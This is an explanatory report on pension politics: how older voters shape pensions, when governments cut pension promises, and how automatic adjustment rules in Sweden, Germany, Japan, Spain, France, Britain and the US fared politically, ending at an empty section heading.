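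In March 2024, Swiss voters approved a proposal to pay pensioners a thirteenth monthly pension each year, with 58.25% of the vote, according to *Umsetzung und Finanzierung der Initiative für eine 13. AHV-Rente* (Eidgenössisches Departement des Innern, the interior ministry, 2024). The supplement equals one month's pension, according to *Die finanziellen Auswirkungen der Initiative «Für ein besseres Leben im Alter»* (Bundesamt für Sozialversicherungen, the social insurance office, 2024). It therefore raises a pensioner's yearly income from the scheme by about 8%.

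Younger voters tended to oppose this increase, while those over 60, especially those in their sixties, voted for it by a large margin. Left-wing voters and people on low incomes also supported it. Most supporters said higher living costs had made it necessary, and about 10% said they would benefit themselves. Opponents worried about higher contributions and taxes. People voted on the increase before the government had settled who would pay for it. The government published its consultation on financing in May 2024.

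This is the clearest case here of older voters helping to obtain a larger pension. Their higher turnout gave them more influence than their numbers alone would have. About 75% of eligible voters over 70 voted, compared with about 43% of those under 40.

On the same day, voters also rejected a proposal to raise the retirement age for both men and women. A majority in every age group voted against it, as did most people who had already retired and had nothing to lose from a later retirement age. Many opponents said that people over 60 already had difficulty finding work, or that 65 was late enough to stop working. They also disliked the proposal's automatic rule for setting the age. The only party whose sympathisers supported it was the FDP, a centre-right liberal party, with 51% in favour. If retirees voted for whatever increases the money available for pensions, more older voters would have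 supported the proposal.

### Do younger people want cuts?

Older people generally support public pensions more strongly, but this does not mean that younger people want to cut them. *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* (Vlandas, 2023) reviews the surveys. One comparison of OECD members found that support for pension spending rose with age in nearly every country, although by very different amounts. A survey of 34 countries in Europe and Central Asia also found more support among older people. In Britain, older people were more likely to favour raising pensions even when average wages and prices were not rising, and this age gap was wider among homeowners than among renters.

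These are differences in the degree of support. If 90% of retirees and 65% of young adults oppose a cut, age matters a great deal, but most people in both groups still oppose it. In 2002 Boeri, Börsch-Supan and Tabellini reported that most citizens in Germany and Italy disapproved of reforms that cut pensions (cited in Hollanders and Koster). Retirees were far from a majority in either country at the time, so many people of working age must have disapproved too.

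This does not fit well with the simplest voting models, in which the youngest workers oppose the system because they earn too little on their contributions. Young workers may favour pensions because they care about their parents, expect to need a pension themselves or do not know how much the system costs them. Surveys rarely distinguish these reasons, and questions about pensions alone do not show how much people would give up to keep them.

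Researchers have learned more by asking people to choose between pensions and other programmes. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, older people were more likely to oppose moving money from pensions to unemployment insurance and support for young jobseekers. Age groups differ particularly sharply over education spending. Across twelve OECD countries, older people were generally less willing to support it, and in most of these countries the gap between age groups was larger than that between income groups. Part of this could come from the values of people born in a particular period rather than from ageing itself. But in a study of 22 countries between 1985 and 2006, Sørensen still found lower support among older people after adjusting for differences between generations.

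Governments seem to respond to these preferences. Vlandas cites research showing that US states and school districts with more elderly residents spend less on education, and that OECD countries that spend more on the old have less capacity to fund childcare and schools. Political power may help retirees protect their pensions when budgets are tight, at the expense of programmes for the young, which a study that looks only for rising pensions would miss.

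### What older voters reward and punish

Older voters can also influence the value of their pensions through other economic policies. Vlandas and Abel Bojar studied 65 elections in more than 25 countries since 2000. Pensioners were less likely to vote for the governing party when inflation was high, but not when unemployment was high. Stock market performance had no significant effect on their votes either, which surprised Vlandas, since many retirees have private pensions or savings.

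Pensioners have good reasons to care more about prices than about jobs. Inflation reduces the value of their savings and of any pension that does not rise with prices or rises only after a delay. In a recession, workers lose their jobs, but governments usually don't cut public pensions, at least for a while.

Vlandas argues that governments facing older electorates protect pensions and keep inflation low, but invest too little in education and families and tolerate weak economic growth. He calls the resulting stagnant economy a "gerontonomia". He gives the example of Britain, where the economy performed poorly but the government protected pensions through the "triple lock", a generous rule for raising them each year. Almost 70% of people over 70 still voted for the governing Conservatives in 2019, while 56% of voters aged 18 to 24 chose Labour.

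In a later study, *Aging advanced capitalist democracies*, Vlandas tests the argument with data on 21 democracies since the 1960s. He finds that older voters care more about pensions than others do and are less likely to punish governments for low growth or unemployment. He also finds that the resulting shift in public spending reduces growth. This effect is harder to establish than the other findings, because ageing also slows growth directly by reducing the share of people who work.

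If Vlandas is right, older voters may be weakening their own pensions in the long run. Contributions come out of wages, so a government that neglects growth will have less money for pensions. A voter of 55 who expects to live to 85 should care a lot about the economy 20 years from now, though a retiree of 75 may reasonably care little about it.

### Do larger pensions bring more retirees to the polls?

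Larger pensions could give retirees more political power by leading more of them to vote. People with higher incomes tend to vote more, and those with large pensions have more to lose from cuts. If so, each increase would make further increases easier to obtain and cuts harder to make.

Ganslmeier, Klymak and Vlandas (2025), in *Pension Benefits and Electoral Participation*, tested this idea by matching the pensions that individual public employees in the US state of Illinois received with official records of whether they had voted. To measure the effect of three reforms that raised benefits, they compared people just on either side of a cut-off for a larger benefit (a regression discontinuity design). These people should be almost identical apart from the money, so a difference in turnout would probably come from the reform. They found no increase in turnout, either soon after the reforms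 or later, and no significant differences by party or income.

*When habit prevails* (2026) reports the same result for an Illinois reform that raised retirees' benefits by 36%. The study covers 93,000 public employees and twelve elections, and even people on low incomes did not vote more often. It suggests that this is because voting is a habit. Older people have usually decided long ago whether to vote, and most of those who might respond to a larger pension already vote.

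These results count against the idea that pension increases automatically make the retirees who receive them politically stronger. But they come from former public employees in one American state, and they cover whether people vote, not whom they vote for. A government that raises pensions may still win over retirees who would have voted anyway. A cut may have a stronger effect than an increase, since people often react more to losing money than to gaining it.

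## When do governments cut pension promises, and which age groups pay?

Governments tend to cut pensions in recessions and raise them in booms. This is surprising because the usual reason for cuts is population ageing, which forecasters can predict decades ahead and which does not speed up in recessions.

The best evidence on timing comes from a database that the economists Beetsma, Klaassen, Romp and van Maurik built for *What drives pension reforms in the OECD?* (2020). It covers pension measures that 23 OECD countries passed between 1970 and 2017. As Beetsma and Romp (2021) explain in *OECD Pension Reform*, the researchers read summaries of legislation from bodies such as the International Labour Organization and the OECD, and recorded each measure in the year it became law, even if it took effect much later. They gave each country one label per year. "Expanding only" means the government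 passed measures that made pensions more generous but no cuts. "Contracting" means it passed at least one cut, such as a later retirement age. Years with both count as contracting because the increases in mixed packages mostly compensated particular groups or bought political support.

| Country-years with | 1970–1993 | 1994–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Increases only | 121 | 102 |
| Cuts, with or without increases | 49 | 186 |
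| No reform | 382 | 264 |

Years with cuts became almost four times as common, while years with only increases became slightly rarer. Within each country, cuts came mostly in bad times. One percentage point less economic growth raised the chance of a cut in a given year by about 1.5 points and lowered the chance of an increase by about as much. An extra point of unemployment raised the chance of a cut by 1.5 points, and an extra point of budget deficit by 0.9. A recession that lowered growth by four points and raised unemployment by three and the deficit by four would raise the chance of a cut by about 14 points, from an average of 21% to about 35%.

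*What Drives Pension Reform Measures in the OECD?* (Beetsma, Romp and van Maurik, 2017) gives the example of the Netherlands, where the debate over the pension age had stagnated for decades. In 2012, under pressure from the financial crisis, politicians agreed within a few weeks on a schedule for raising it.

### Do governments respond to ageing at all?

Beetsma and Romp measured ageing by official 25-year forecasts of the ratio of older people to working-age people. When the average forecast across countries rose by one point, the chance of a cut rose by 0.8 points. But countries with worse forecasts than the average were no more likely to cut pensions, and revisions to a country's own forecast had no significant effect either. Governments therefore seem to respond to ageing across rich countries rather than to news about their own populations.

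The average forecast rose over most of the period, so anything else that rose with it, such as the cost of maturing pension schemes or pressure from international organisations, could produce the same result. The estimated effect of revised forecasts is also imprecise. For each point by which the forecast worsens, the estimates are compatible with anything from a slight fall in the chance of a cut to a rise of nearly three points. In one version of the analysis, cuts were significantly more likely when a country's forecast had worsened a lot since its last reform. The 2021 paper was subtitled "it is the business cycle, not the demography", but the published version, *OECD Pension reform* (2023), has a milder subtitle that mentions both.

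*Economic Crises, High Public Pension Spending and Blame-avoidance Strategies* (Fernandez, 2010) also linked pension cuts to economic conditions. It counted 62 cuts in 14 rich countries between 1981 and 2005, an average of about one every six years per country. Germany passed seven, including a freeze on indexation in 1982, deductions for early retirement in 1989 and a lower accrual rate in 2001. Cuts followed one another more quickly when growth was low and pension spending was high, but the evidence that ageing mattered was weak.

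Fernandez also found that cuts were more likely in the year after an election, when voters have the most time to forget them. An analysis of the larger database, reported on VoxEU, found that political variables played almost no role. The findings may differ because that analysis counted every measure, including minor ones that a government can pass at any time, while Fernandez looked for laws that made pensions less generous in the long run.

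### Why wait for a recession?

Beetsma and Romp explain the timing by the political cost of changing pensions. In their model, a government pays a fixed cost *K* in lost support whenever it changes the pension, however small the change. Let *F* be what it would gain this year by moving the pension to the level that suits current conditions, and let *π* be the weight it gives to next year relative to this year. This weight is well below 1, mainly because the government may lose office. If raising and lowering pensions cost the same, the government will certainly wait if

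*F ≤ (1 − π)K*

and will certainly act if

*F > (1 + π)K*

Between these two values, forecasts of ageing can affect the government's decision. The first condition holds because postponing a cost of *K* by a year saves it *(1 − π)K*, which is at least as much as it would gain by acting now.

Beetsma and Romp set *π* at 0.75. If *K* is 4, the government waits as long as the gain is at most 1 and acts once it exceeds 7. Suppose ageing raises the gain from zero by 0.2 a year. After 30 years the gain is 6, and the government may still be waiting. A severe recession could raise it to 8 in one year, and one will probably come before ageing alone pushes the gain past 7. When the government acts, it also takes into account all the ageing since the last reform, so ageing can affect the size of the cut even if the recession determines its date.

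This explanation is plausible, but the model predicts actual reforms only moderately well. Beetsma and Romp chose its political costs for each country to fit the data. Half of the cuts it predicted came in the predicted year or the next. Random guesses would have met this standard nearly 40% of the time, since governments passed cuts in about 21% of years.

The model also does not easily explain series of connected reforms. The Netherlands legislated on its retirement age in 2012, 2015, 2019 and 2020. Romp (2025) acknowledges in *Pension reforms* that if each change had a large fixed cost, the government should have made one big change. Another explanation is that a crisis makes cuts politically easier by convincing voters that something has to change. Romp points out that this does not explain why governments raise pensions in booms. Both mechanisms may contribute.

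### What each instrument does to a pension

A government that decides to save money on pensions has several ways to do it, and the choice largely determines who pays.

**A later retirement age** takes away years of pension from future retirees but doesn't affect people who have already retired. If the age rises from 65 to 67, someone who dies at 75 loses two of ten years of payments, or 20%, while someone who dies at 90 loses 8%.

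A longer averaging period usually reduces the earnings used to calculate a pension, because it includes more low-paid years. A lower accrual rate adds to this loss, while a higher one can offset it. Slovenia, for example, is moving from the best 24 years to the best 35 while raising the total accrual for a 40-year career from 63.5% to 70%. A worker who always earned the average wage will start with a pension of 70% of that wage instead of 63.5%. If another worker's pay rises steadily from 60% to 140% of the average wage over 40 years, her best 24 years average 116% and her best 35 average 105%. The higher accrual almost entirely offsets the longer averaging period, so her starting pension stays at about 73.5% of the average wage.

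According to the OECD, Czechia is lowering its accrual rate and will gradually count only 90% of the lower band of earnings, which it used to count in full. For someone who works for 40 years and never earns above that band, the earnings-related part of the pension falls from 60% of earnings to 52%.

**Taxing benefits** reduces a pension without changing the amount the pension agency announces. If half of a 12,000 pension becomes taxable and the retiree pays tax at 20%, she loses 1,200, or 10% of her pension. Poorer retirees may owe no tax and lose nothing.

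**Weaker indexation** takes little in the first year and more in every year after that. In the earlier example, with wages rising 1.5% a year faster than prices, a pension tied to prices lost about 26% in 20 years compared with one tied to wages. Slovenia is moving between these extremes. Its pensions used to rise by 60% of wage growth and 40% of inflation, and by 2045 the weights will be 20% and 80%:

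| Yearly increase follows | Pension relative to wages after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Wages | 100% |
| 60% wages, 40% prices | 89% |
| 20% wages, 80% prices | 79% |
| Prices | 74% |

A Slovenian who retires in 2045 after a career at the average wage will therefore start with a pension 10% higher than under the old rules, but after about 16 years the pension will be lower than the old rules would have provided. People who had already retired before the reform get the weaker indexation without the higher accrual. If the indexation weights change in equal steps, their pensions will be about 6% smaller in 2045 than under the old rule.

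**Higher contributions** put the cost on workers instead, and most of all on the youngest.

### How governments avoid blame

Most of these instruments allow a government to delay the loss or make it hard to notice. Pierson (1996) argues in *The New Politics of the Welfare State* that this is central to how governments cut social programmes. Governments want credit for raising pensions, but when they cut them they mostly want to avoid blame. If a government takes 1,000 from each of a million retirees and spreads the savings across 20 million taxpayers, the retirees will notice the loss, but each taxpayer gains only 50. Voters also react more strongly to losses than to gains, and retirees often have organisations that tell them what they stand to lose. The largest in the United States, the AARP, had 28 million members by the late 1980s.

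According to Pierson, governments can limit the political damage from a pension cut by making its effects hard to see, compensating the groups that matter most at elections, or persuading the opposition to share responsibility. Delaying a cut helps to hide its effects, because the politicians responsible have often left office by the time people lose money.

Grandfathering can also be fair. A 30-year-old who learns that she will retire two years later than she expected has decades to save or change her plans, while a 64-year-old has almost no time. A government that cared only about fairness would also protect people close to retirement, though perhaps not 45-year-olds.

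Phase-in periods fit Pierson's account well. In *The political process and phase-in period of pension reforms*, Romp (2024) assembled 1,828 reform packages from 23 countries between 1970 and 2023. Cuts took an average of seven years to take full effect, and increases just over two. A higher retirement age took about ten years to phase in. These averages come from the better-documented packages, because Romp could not classify the other 45% as cuts or increases. He found no significant link between ageing and the length of the phase-in period.

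Workers cannot always rely on the date set for a higher retirement age, even when it is many years away. Italy, France, Portugal and the Netherlands all sped up increases that they had already legislated. Romp finds this puzzling because the governments had learned almost nothing new about ageing in the meantime. Perhaps it is easier to bring forward a change that voters have already accepted than to propose it for the first time.

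Pierson studied Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden and concluded that welfare states were very hard to dismantle. Britain did radically cut its earnings-related pension, but that scheme dated only from 1975, so people had not yet built up large claims. But Pierson was writing before most of the cuts in the timing database, and a series of modest cuts can add up to a large one.

### The United States in 1983

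In the early 1980s, Social Security was running short of money. Pierson reports that Republicans feared losing votes and refused to act without the Democrats. Svahn and Ross report in *Social Security Amendments of 1983* that a bipartisan commission's proposals of 20 January 1983 became law on 20 April. Relying on a commission protected both parties from blame but ruled out radical changes.

Existing retirees paid part of the cost. Congress delayed their yearly cost-of-living increase from July to January. With inflation at 4%, a six-month delay makes payments about 4% lower for half of each year, or about 2% lower over the year. Retirees with higher incomes also had to pay income tax on up to half of their benefits. Workers paid through payroll tax increases that Congress brought forward.

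The largest cut fell on people who were still far from retirement. The age for a full pension was to rise from 65 to 67 over 22 years, with an 11-year pause at 66, as the Social Security Administration's *Retirement Age* explains. Congress justified this by pointing to longer lives and better health. People can still claim a pension at 62, but the reduction for doing so grows as the full retirement age rises. The resulting loss depends on year of birth:

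| Year of birth | Age reached in 1983 | Full retirement age | Share of full pension at 62 | Change from old law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 or earlier | 46 or over | 65 | 80% | None |
| 1938 | 45 | 65 and 2 months | 79.2% | −1% |
| 1943–1954 | 29–40 | 66 | 75% | −6% |
| 1960 or later | 23 or under | 67 | 70% | −12.5% |

The first people affected had 20 years' notice, and those born in 1960 will not reach full retirement age until 2027, 44 years after the vote. Congress exempted everyone aged 46 or over from this part of the law. The median age of voters in presidential elections at the time was about 45, so the exemption covered roughly the older half of the electorate. Many of those who would lose the most were too young to vote or not yet born.

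The average loss over a lifetime is smaller than the monthly payments in the table suggest, because later generations can expect to draw them for longer. Some people gained, because Congress also raised the bonus for claiming late from 3% to 8% a year, according to the Social Security Administration. Someone born in 1960 who waits until 70 will get 124% of a full pension, compared with 115% if the full retirement age and the bonus had stayed the same. The reform therefore took most from younger people who could not keep working or afford to wait.

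### Italy in 1995

Italy's exemption was much more generous to older workers. The 1995 reform replaced an earnings-based formula with notional accounts. The pension agency records each worker's contributions in an account and adds interest in line with economic growth. At retirement, it converts the balance into a pension based on life expectancy at that age. The money is not invested, so the scheme remains pay-as-you-go. The OECD notes that the accounts generally produce lower pensions than the old formula.

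Workers who had contributed for at least 18 years by the end of 1995 kept the old formula for their whole careers. Those with fewer years kept it only for the years they had already worked. People who started work in 1996 or later came entirely under the new accounts.

Suppose the old formula gives a pension of 2% of earnings for each year of work and the accounts give the equivalent of 1.5%. For people who start work at 20 and contribute for 40 years, the reform has these effects:

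| Year of birth | Years paid in by end of 1995 | Pension as share of earnings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 20 | 80% | None |
| 1958 | 17 | 68.5% | 14% |
| 1965 | 10 | 65% | 19% |
| 1975 | 0 | 60% | 25% |

The 1.5% is only an illustration, since the actual figure depends on economic growth and retirement age. But the law itself sets the sharp break at 18 years of contributions. A worker with 17 years lost a large part of her future pension, while a colleague with 18 lost nothing. Two people of the same age could also be treated differently if one had gone to university or stopped work to raise children.

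Because Italy protected existing claims so fully, the savings were slow to arrive. A worker with 17 years of contributions in 1995 completed a 40-year career only in 2018, and the first people to work 40 years entirely under the new system will finish around 2035. In 2011, during the euro crisis, a new government put everyone's subsequent years of work under the accounts, including those of workers exempted in 1995. The change slightly reduced the gap between generations, and its timing fits the finding that cuts come in recessions.

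More recently, Italy has raised the contribution requirement for the group that had already lost the most. People who started work after 1995 could retire at 64 after 20 years of contributions if they met certain conditions. The minimum rose to 25 years in 2025 and will rise to 30 in 2030.

### Reforms since 2023

Korea's 2025 reform raises contributions to 13% of wages, in yearly steps of half a percentage point from 2026, and cancels a planned cut in pensions. The target replacement rate for an average earner with a 40-year career was due to fall to 40% by 2028, but will now be 43%.

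How good a deal this is depends on age. Suppose that wages stay constant, that each year of work earns one-fortieth of a full pension and that retirement lasts 20 years. Compared with the old rules, and counting the employer's half of the contributions, workers pay and receive the following amounts as a share of one year's wage:

| Years of work left after 2025 | Extra contributions | Extra pension |
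|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14% | 10% |
| 20 | 66% | 29% |
| 40 | 146% | 59% |

Workers close to retirement almost break even, while the youngest pay much more than they get back. But the old rules did not raise enough money to pay the promised pensions, so young workers would probably have faced higher contributions or lower pensions later anyway. The OECD expects further reforms.

Ireland made a similar choice on a smaller scale. It cancelled a plan to raise the pension age from 66 to 68 and is raising contributions instead. Slovenia spread the cost more widely by weakening indexation for people already retired and raising the retirement age from 65 to 67 between 2028 and 2035, or from 60 to 62 for people with 40 years of contributions. Czechia is also raising its retirement age to 67, but will not reach that age until 2056.

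China's leaders have also been cautious, even though they do not face competitive elections. In September 2024 the legislature voted to raise the retirement age gradually over 15 years from January 2025. It will rise from 60 to 63 for men, and from 50 to 55 or from 55 to 58 for women. People who had already retired were exempt. Fear of protest may have a similar effect to fear of losing votes, though a slow increase also gives workers and employers time to adjust.

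Meanwhile, many governments have been increasing pensions despite ageing populations. Mexico now guarantees retirees in its mandatory savings scheme 100% of their last salary, up to the average salary of people covered by social security. Retirees can qualify after as little as 20 years of contributions. The OECD says it is unclear how Mexico will pay for this in the long run. Chile and Slovakia have also made their pensions more generous.

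In May 2025 the Danish parliament confirmed that the retirement age will rise to 70 in 2040, which affects people now aged about 55 or younger. Denmark ties the retirement age to life expectancy. If the link stays as it is, people who started work at 22 in 2024 will not reach retirement age until 74, though the government may soften the link before then.

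## Do rules that adjust pensions automatically survive politics?

Denmark's link between the retirement age and life expectancy is an automatic adjustment mechanism, a law that changes pensions, contributions or the retirement age when demography or finances change. The Danish parliament still has to confirm each increase, but most of these mechanisms need no vote. Hindriks and Cetin (2025), in *Sustainability of pension reforms*, report that two-thirds of OECD countries use automatic adjustment mechanisms. Some of these rules have cut pensions as their designers intended, but governments have paused, softened or abolished many of them, often just before they would have cost voters money.

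### Why a legislature would tie its own hands

Under an ordinary pension law, pensions stay as they are until somebody proposes a cut, whereas a cut under an automatic rule takes effect unless somebody proposes to stop it. A government that fears blame can therefore let pensions fall without voting to reduce them.

A legislature may also distrust its successors. If the electorate is ageing, a majority for restraining pensions may be gone in 15 years, as Sinn and Uebelmesser predicted for Germany. Reformers therefore have a reason to write future cuts into law while they still can. Hindriks and Cetin cite the economist Axel Börsch-Supan for the related aim of securing a scheme's finances gradually and protecting it from "disruptive" political intervention.

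Automatic adjustment may also benefit workers. The OECD notes that pension systems without it are especially sensitive to errors in birth forecasts. A 30-year-old worker can plan more easily for a pension that shrinks by a known formula than for one that a future government will cut at an unknown date.

### What the rules respond to

The simplest design links the retirement age to life expectancy. Denmark, Estonia, Greece and Italy raise the age by a full year for each year added to life expectancy. In the earlier example, people worked from 20 to 65 and died at 80. If they live to 84, this full link moves retirement to 69, and the number of workers per retiree rises from 3 to almost 3.3. The Netherlands also had a full link, but in 2019 its government agreed to freeze the age for two years and then raise it by only eight months for each added year of life expectancy. With the eight-month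 link, people in the example would retire at about 67 years and 8 months, and there would be 2.9 workers per retiree.

Rules that link pensions to life expectancy now require smaller adjustments than their designers expected. According to the OECD, life expectancy at 65 rose by about 1.6 years per decade for men and 1.4 for women between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s, but the gains have since slowed to 0.9 and 0.8 years per decade. These rules also don't account for low birth rates.

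Other countries deal with this by linking pensions to total wages or to the number of contributors. If the average wage grows by 2% and the number of workers falls by 1%, total wages grow by about 1%, so a scheme with a fixed contribution rate can raise its total spending by about 1%. Latvia and Poland raise workers' notional accounts in line with total wages, and Italy uses GDP. Lithuania adjusts pensions fully to total wages, while Estonia bases 80% of the adjustment on total contributions and 20% on prices.

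Sweden and Norway instead raise account balances in line with the average wage, so a shrinking workforce does not automatically lower what the scheme owes. Sweden therefore added a balancing rule, which slows indexation whenever the scheme's liabilities exceed its assets.

### Sweden's brake

A pay-as-you-go scheme has few assets in the usual sense, so the Swedish rule has to put a value on future contributions. It multiplies a year's contributions by the average time between a krona coming in and going out again as a pension, which is about 32 years. In a stable population, this is the amount of pension debt that the contributions can support. The rule adds the scheme's buffer fund, a reserve invested in shares and bonds, and divides the total by everything the scheme owes to workers and retirees:

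*balance ratio = (value of contributions + buffer fund) ÷ pension liability*

If the ratio is below 1, the agency multiplies that year's indexation by it. The brake reduces workers' account balances as well as pensions in payment, so workers and pensioners share the loss.

The financial crisis of 2008 wiped out about a fifth of the buffer fund and pushed the ratio below 1 for the first time. Before the brake could take effect, parliament changed the formula so that it used the fund's average value over three years rather than its current value:

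| End of 2008, billion kronor | Original formula | Amended formula |
|---|---|---|
| Value of contributions | 6,477 | 6,477 |
| Buffer fund | 707 | 821 |
| Pension liability | 7,428 | 7,428 |
| Balance ratio | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| Change in pensions in 2010 | −4.5% | −3.0% |

The last row also reflects Sweden's normal indexation. In normal years, pensions rise by the growth in average income minus 1.6 percentage points, because the starting pension already includes that much growth in advance. The income index for 2010 rose by only 0.3%, so under the amended formula pensions were multiplied by 1.003 × 0.983 ÷ 1.016 = 0.970, a fall of 3%.

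The amendment postponed part of the loss, and pensions fell by another 4.3% in 2011. The government cut income tax for pensioners in 2010 and 2011, and both political blocs campaigned on further cuts for them before the September 2010 election. The brake balanced the pension scheme, but the tax cuts shifted part of the cost to general taxpayers.

Once the economy recovered, the rule let pensions grow faster than usual until they returned to their normal path in 2018. Parliament has since softened the brake again, and it now applies only a third of any shortfall each year. The brake is still among the strongest examples of an automatic rule working. Pensions already being paid fell in money terms two years running, one of them an election year, and the parties that had designed the system together kept it. The same parliament would probably not have voted for a 3% cut without the rule.

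### Germany's formula and the floor under it

Since 2005, Germany has raised pensions each year by a formula that starts with wage growth and subtracts a "sustainability factor" for ageing. If the number of pensioners per contributor rises by 2%, the factor reduces the increase by a quarter of that, or 0.5 percentage points. If wages rise by 3%, pensions then rise by about 2.5%. After 20 such years, pensions would be almost 10% lower relative to wages. Workers would pay the rest of the cost of ageing through higher contributions or taxes.

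German governments began to override the formula within three years. In 2008 they skipped another part of it, which raised that year's increase from about 0.5% to 1.1%. In 2009, a few months before an election, parliament guaranteed that pensions would never fall in money terms, even if wages did. A 2018 law set a floor of 48% for the pension level until 2025. The pension level is the pension of somebody who earned the average wage for 45 years, as a share of the current average wage after social contributions. In December 2025, parliament extended the floor to 2031 and had the federal budget pay the extra cost.

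The sustainability factor is therefore still in the law but has no effect for now. BMAS's *Stabilität und Gerechtigkeit in der Rente auch in Zukunft* (2026), a paper by the German labour ministry, says it will take effect again in 2032. Without further reform, the ministry expects the pension level to fall to 46.1% by 2050, about 4% below the floor, while contributions rise above 21% of wages.

In June 2026 a German government commission delivered 33 recommendations, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the labour minister, Bärbel Bas, promised to enact in full, according to ntv's *Merz* (2026). By late November the ministry was describing a version it had adapted "where necessary". It would link the retirement age to life expectancy, raising the age by about half a year per decade, and create a funded pension on the Swedish model. It would also strengthen the sustainability factor somewhat,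 but a transitional supplement would keep the pension level for new retirees at least as high as today until the funded pension starts to pay out.

The Straits Times' *German coalition agrees to scale back early retirement option, sources say* (2026) reported a deal on 1 December to gradually restrict penalty-free early retirement for people with 45 years of contributions. Two days later, Rhein-Zeitung's *Wie sich der Rentenkompromiss auswirken würde* (2026) described the coalition parties as close to a final compromise. The bill is not yet law, and the cabinet plans to approve it this month. If it passes, Germany will have introduced one automatic rule while another remains suspended.

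### Japan's rule in a country without inflation

In 2004, Japan fixed the final level of its pension contribution rate at 18.3% of wages from 2017 and made pensions absorb the rest of the cost of ageing. Each year the government reduces indexation to reflect the fall in the number of contributors and the rise in life expectancy. The designers expected these reductions to average about 0.9 percentage points a year and to end by 2023.

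But the law also protected pensions from falling in money terms. If prices and wages rose by 0.5%, a 0.9-point reduction was limited to 0.5 points, and if they fell, the reduction did not apply. Japan had almost no inflation for most of the following decade, so the reduction did not take effect until 2015. Meanwhile, the government's standard measure of pension generosity, a model couple's pension as a share of working men's average take-home pay, rose from 59.3% in 2004 to 62.7% in 2014, although the plan had been for it to fall to about 50%.

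Because contributions are fixed, paying current retirees more means paying later retirees less. The protection therefore moved part of the loss from people who were retired in the 2000s to those who will retire in the 2030s and 2040s. A 2016 law lets the government carry missed reductions forward to years with more inflation. Since prices started rising again, the rule has worked almost unnoticed. In 2024, pensions rose by 2.7% instead of 3.1%. But in 2025 parliament also took steps toward ending the reductions early for the basic pension, which would otherwise shrink for decades.

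### Repeals and pauses in Spain, Italy and France

Spain passed two automatic rules in 2013. One held yearly increases at 0.25% whenever the pension system was in deficit. The other, the sustainability factor, was to reduce new pensions from 2019 as life expectancy rose. The 0.25% increase cost pensioners little while prices were flat, but by 2017 inflation was about 2%, so they were losing nearly 2% of their purchasing power a year. Large protests followed in early 2018. The government needed a Basque party's votes to pass its budget, and in exchange it raised pensions by 1.6% and postponed the sustainability factor to 2023.

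A new government repealed both rules in 2021, and Spanish pensions now rise with prices. The sustainability factor, which would have put the cost of longer lives on retirees, never reduced any pension. Spain replaced it with an additional contribution from workers and employers, which started at 0.6% of wages in 2023 and will reach 1.2% in 2029, so workers now bear part of that cost.

Italy has kept its rules but often applies them late. The factors that convert notional accounts into pensions were due to be updated for longer life expectancy in 2005, but governments delayed this until 2010. In 2019 another government froze the link to life expectancy for people who retire early after a long career. The general retirement age was due to rise from 67 by three months in 2027, but parliament has postponed two of those months to 2028.

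France's 2023 reform set a fixed timetable rather than an automatic rule, but it shows how quickly a later majority can stop a change phased in over years. The reform raises the minimum retirement age from 62 to 64, by three months for each birth year. The government passed it without a final vote in the National Assembly, using article 49.3 of the constitution, which lets a bill through unless the Assembly brings the government down. In late 2025, Sébastien Lecornu's government had no majority for its social security budget and won over the Socialists by suspending the increase until 2028, leaving the age at 62 years and 9 months. Aqui's *Suspension réforme retraites* estimates that this affects 3.5 million people born between 1964 and 1968, who can retire three months earlier on average.

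A year later the Assembly rejected the social security budget for 2027. On the night of 16 to 17 November, the right and centre used their Senate majority to put the reform back into the bill, as Public Sénat's *Budget de la Sécu : le Sénat prévoit de voter le retour* (2026) had reported they would. Yehaiten (2026), in *Retraite à 64 ans : le Sénat rétablit la réforme suspendue*, calls the vote mainly symbolic, because the government opposes it and the Assembly was unlikely to accept it. A joint committee of seven deputies and seven senators failed to agree on 26 November, according to LCP's *Budget de la Sécu*, and an Assembly committee rejected the bill again on 2 December.

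The suspension therefore remains in force. The full Assembly takes up the bill on 8 December. Perreau (2026) explains in *PLFSS 2027 : après un nouveau rejet en commission* that the government may use article 49.3 again or put the budget into effect by ordinance, which no government has done since the present constitution began in 1958. Officials think an ordinance would have to follow the government's original text. Neither route is likely to bring the Senate's amendment into law.

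The same Senate was gentler on people who had already retired. Jacquot (2026), in *Budget 2027 : coup de théâtre, le Sénat renonce à supprimer l’abattement*, reports that it voted to raise basic pensions fully in line with inflation. To pay for this, its finance committee wanted to abolish a 10% tax allowance for pensioners, but the senators only capped it at €1,000. Their budget would have made people in their late fifties and early sixties work longer but taken relatively little from current pensioners.

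### The British triple lock

Automatic rules can also work in pensioners' favour. Since 2011 the British state pension has risen each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation or 2.5%. This is more generous than following wages or prices alone, because pensioners get the larger increase every year. Suppose prices rise by 10% and wages by 5% in one year, and prices by 3% and wages by 8% in the next. Wages and prices have each gone up by about 13% over the two years, but the pension has gone up by nearly 19%. Wages fall behind the pension in the first year and never catch up, so the pension gains more when the economy fluctuates more.

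The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal watchdog, estimated in 2025 that the triple lock would cost £15.5 billion a year by 2029–30, about three times the original forecast. Yet governments have broken the rule only once. Wage growth jumped to 8.3% in 2021, largely because employees were returning to full pay after the pandemic, and the government left wages out of the calculation for a year, raising pensions by 3.1%. The following year it applied the full rule again and raised them by 10.1%.

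Most of the triple lock is a political promise, since the law requires only that pensions rise in line with wages. It has still outlasted Spain's rules, which were law. Pierson's account of blame helps explain why, since millions of pensioners would lose money immediately if a government dropped the triple lock.

### The American deadline

US Social Security has no formula that adjusts pensions as the population ages, but its spending is limited. Once the retirement fund's reserves run out, which the 2026 trustees' report projects for late 2032, the fund can pay only the 78% of scheduled benefits that its income covers. A retiree due $2,000 a month would get $1,560, or the full amount late, since the law does not say how the agency should handle the shortage.

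The Swedish brake cut pensions by 3% in its first year and also reduced workers' accounts. The American limit cuts nothing for decades and then lowers benefits by 22% in one step, including for people aged 90 who have no way to make up the loss. Governments usually phase in cuts over several years, so Congress seems unlikely to let this one happen all at once.

So far, the limit has worked as a deadline. It forced the 1983 rescue. In 2015, about a year before the separate disability fund would have run out, Congress moved some payroll tax revenue to it from the retirement fund. Neither fund has ever had to cut benefits. The deadline determines roughly when Congress has to act, but Congress can still choose between higher taxes, lower benefits and a transfer from the general budget. The deadline also encourages delay, because the fund can pay full benefits until its reserves run out.

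### A stress test of European reforms

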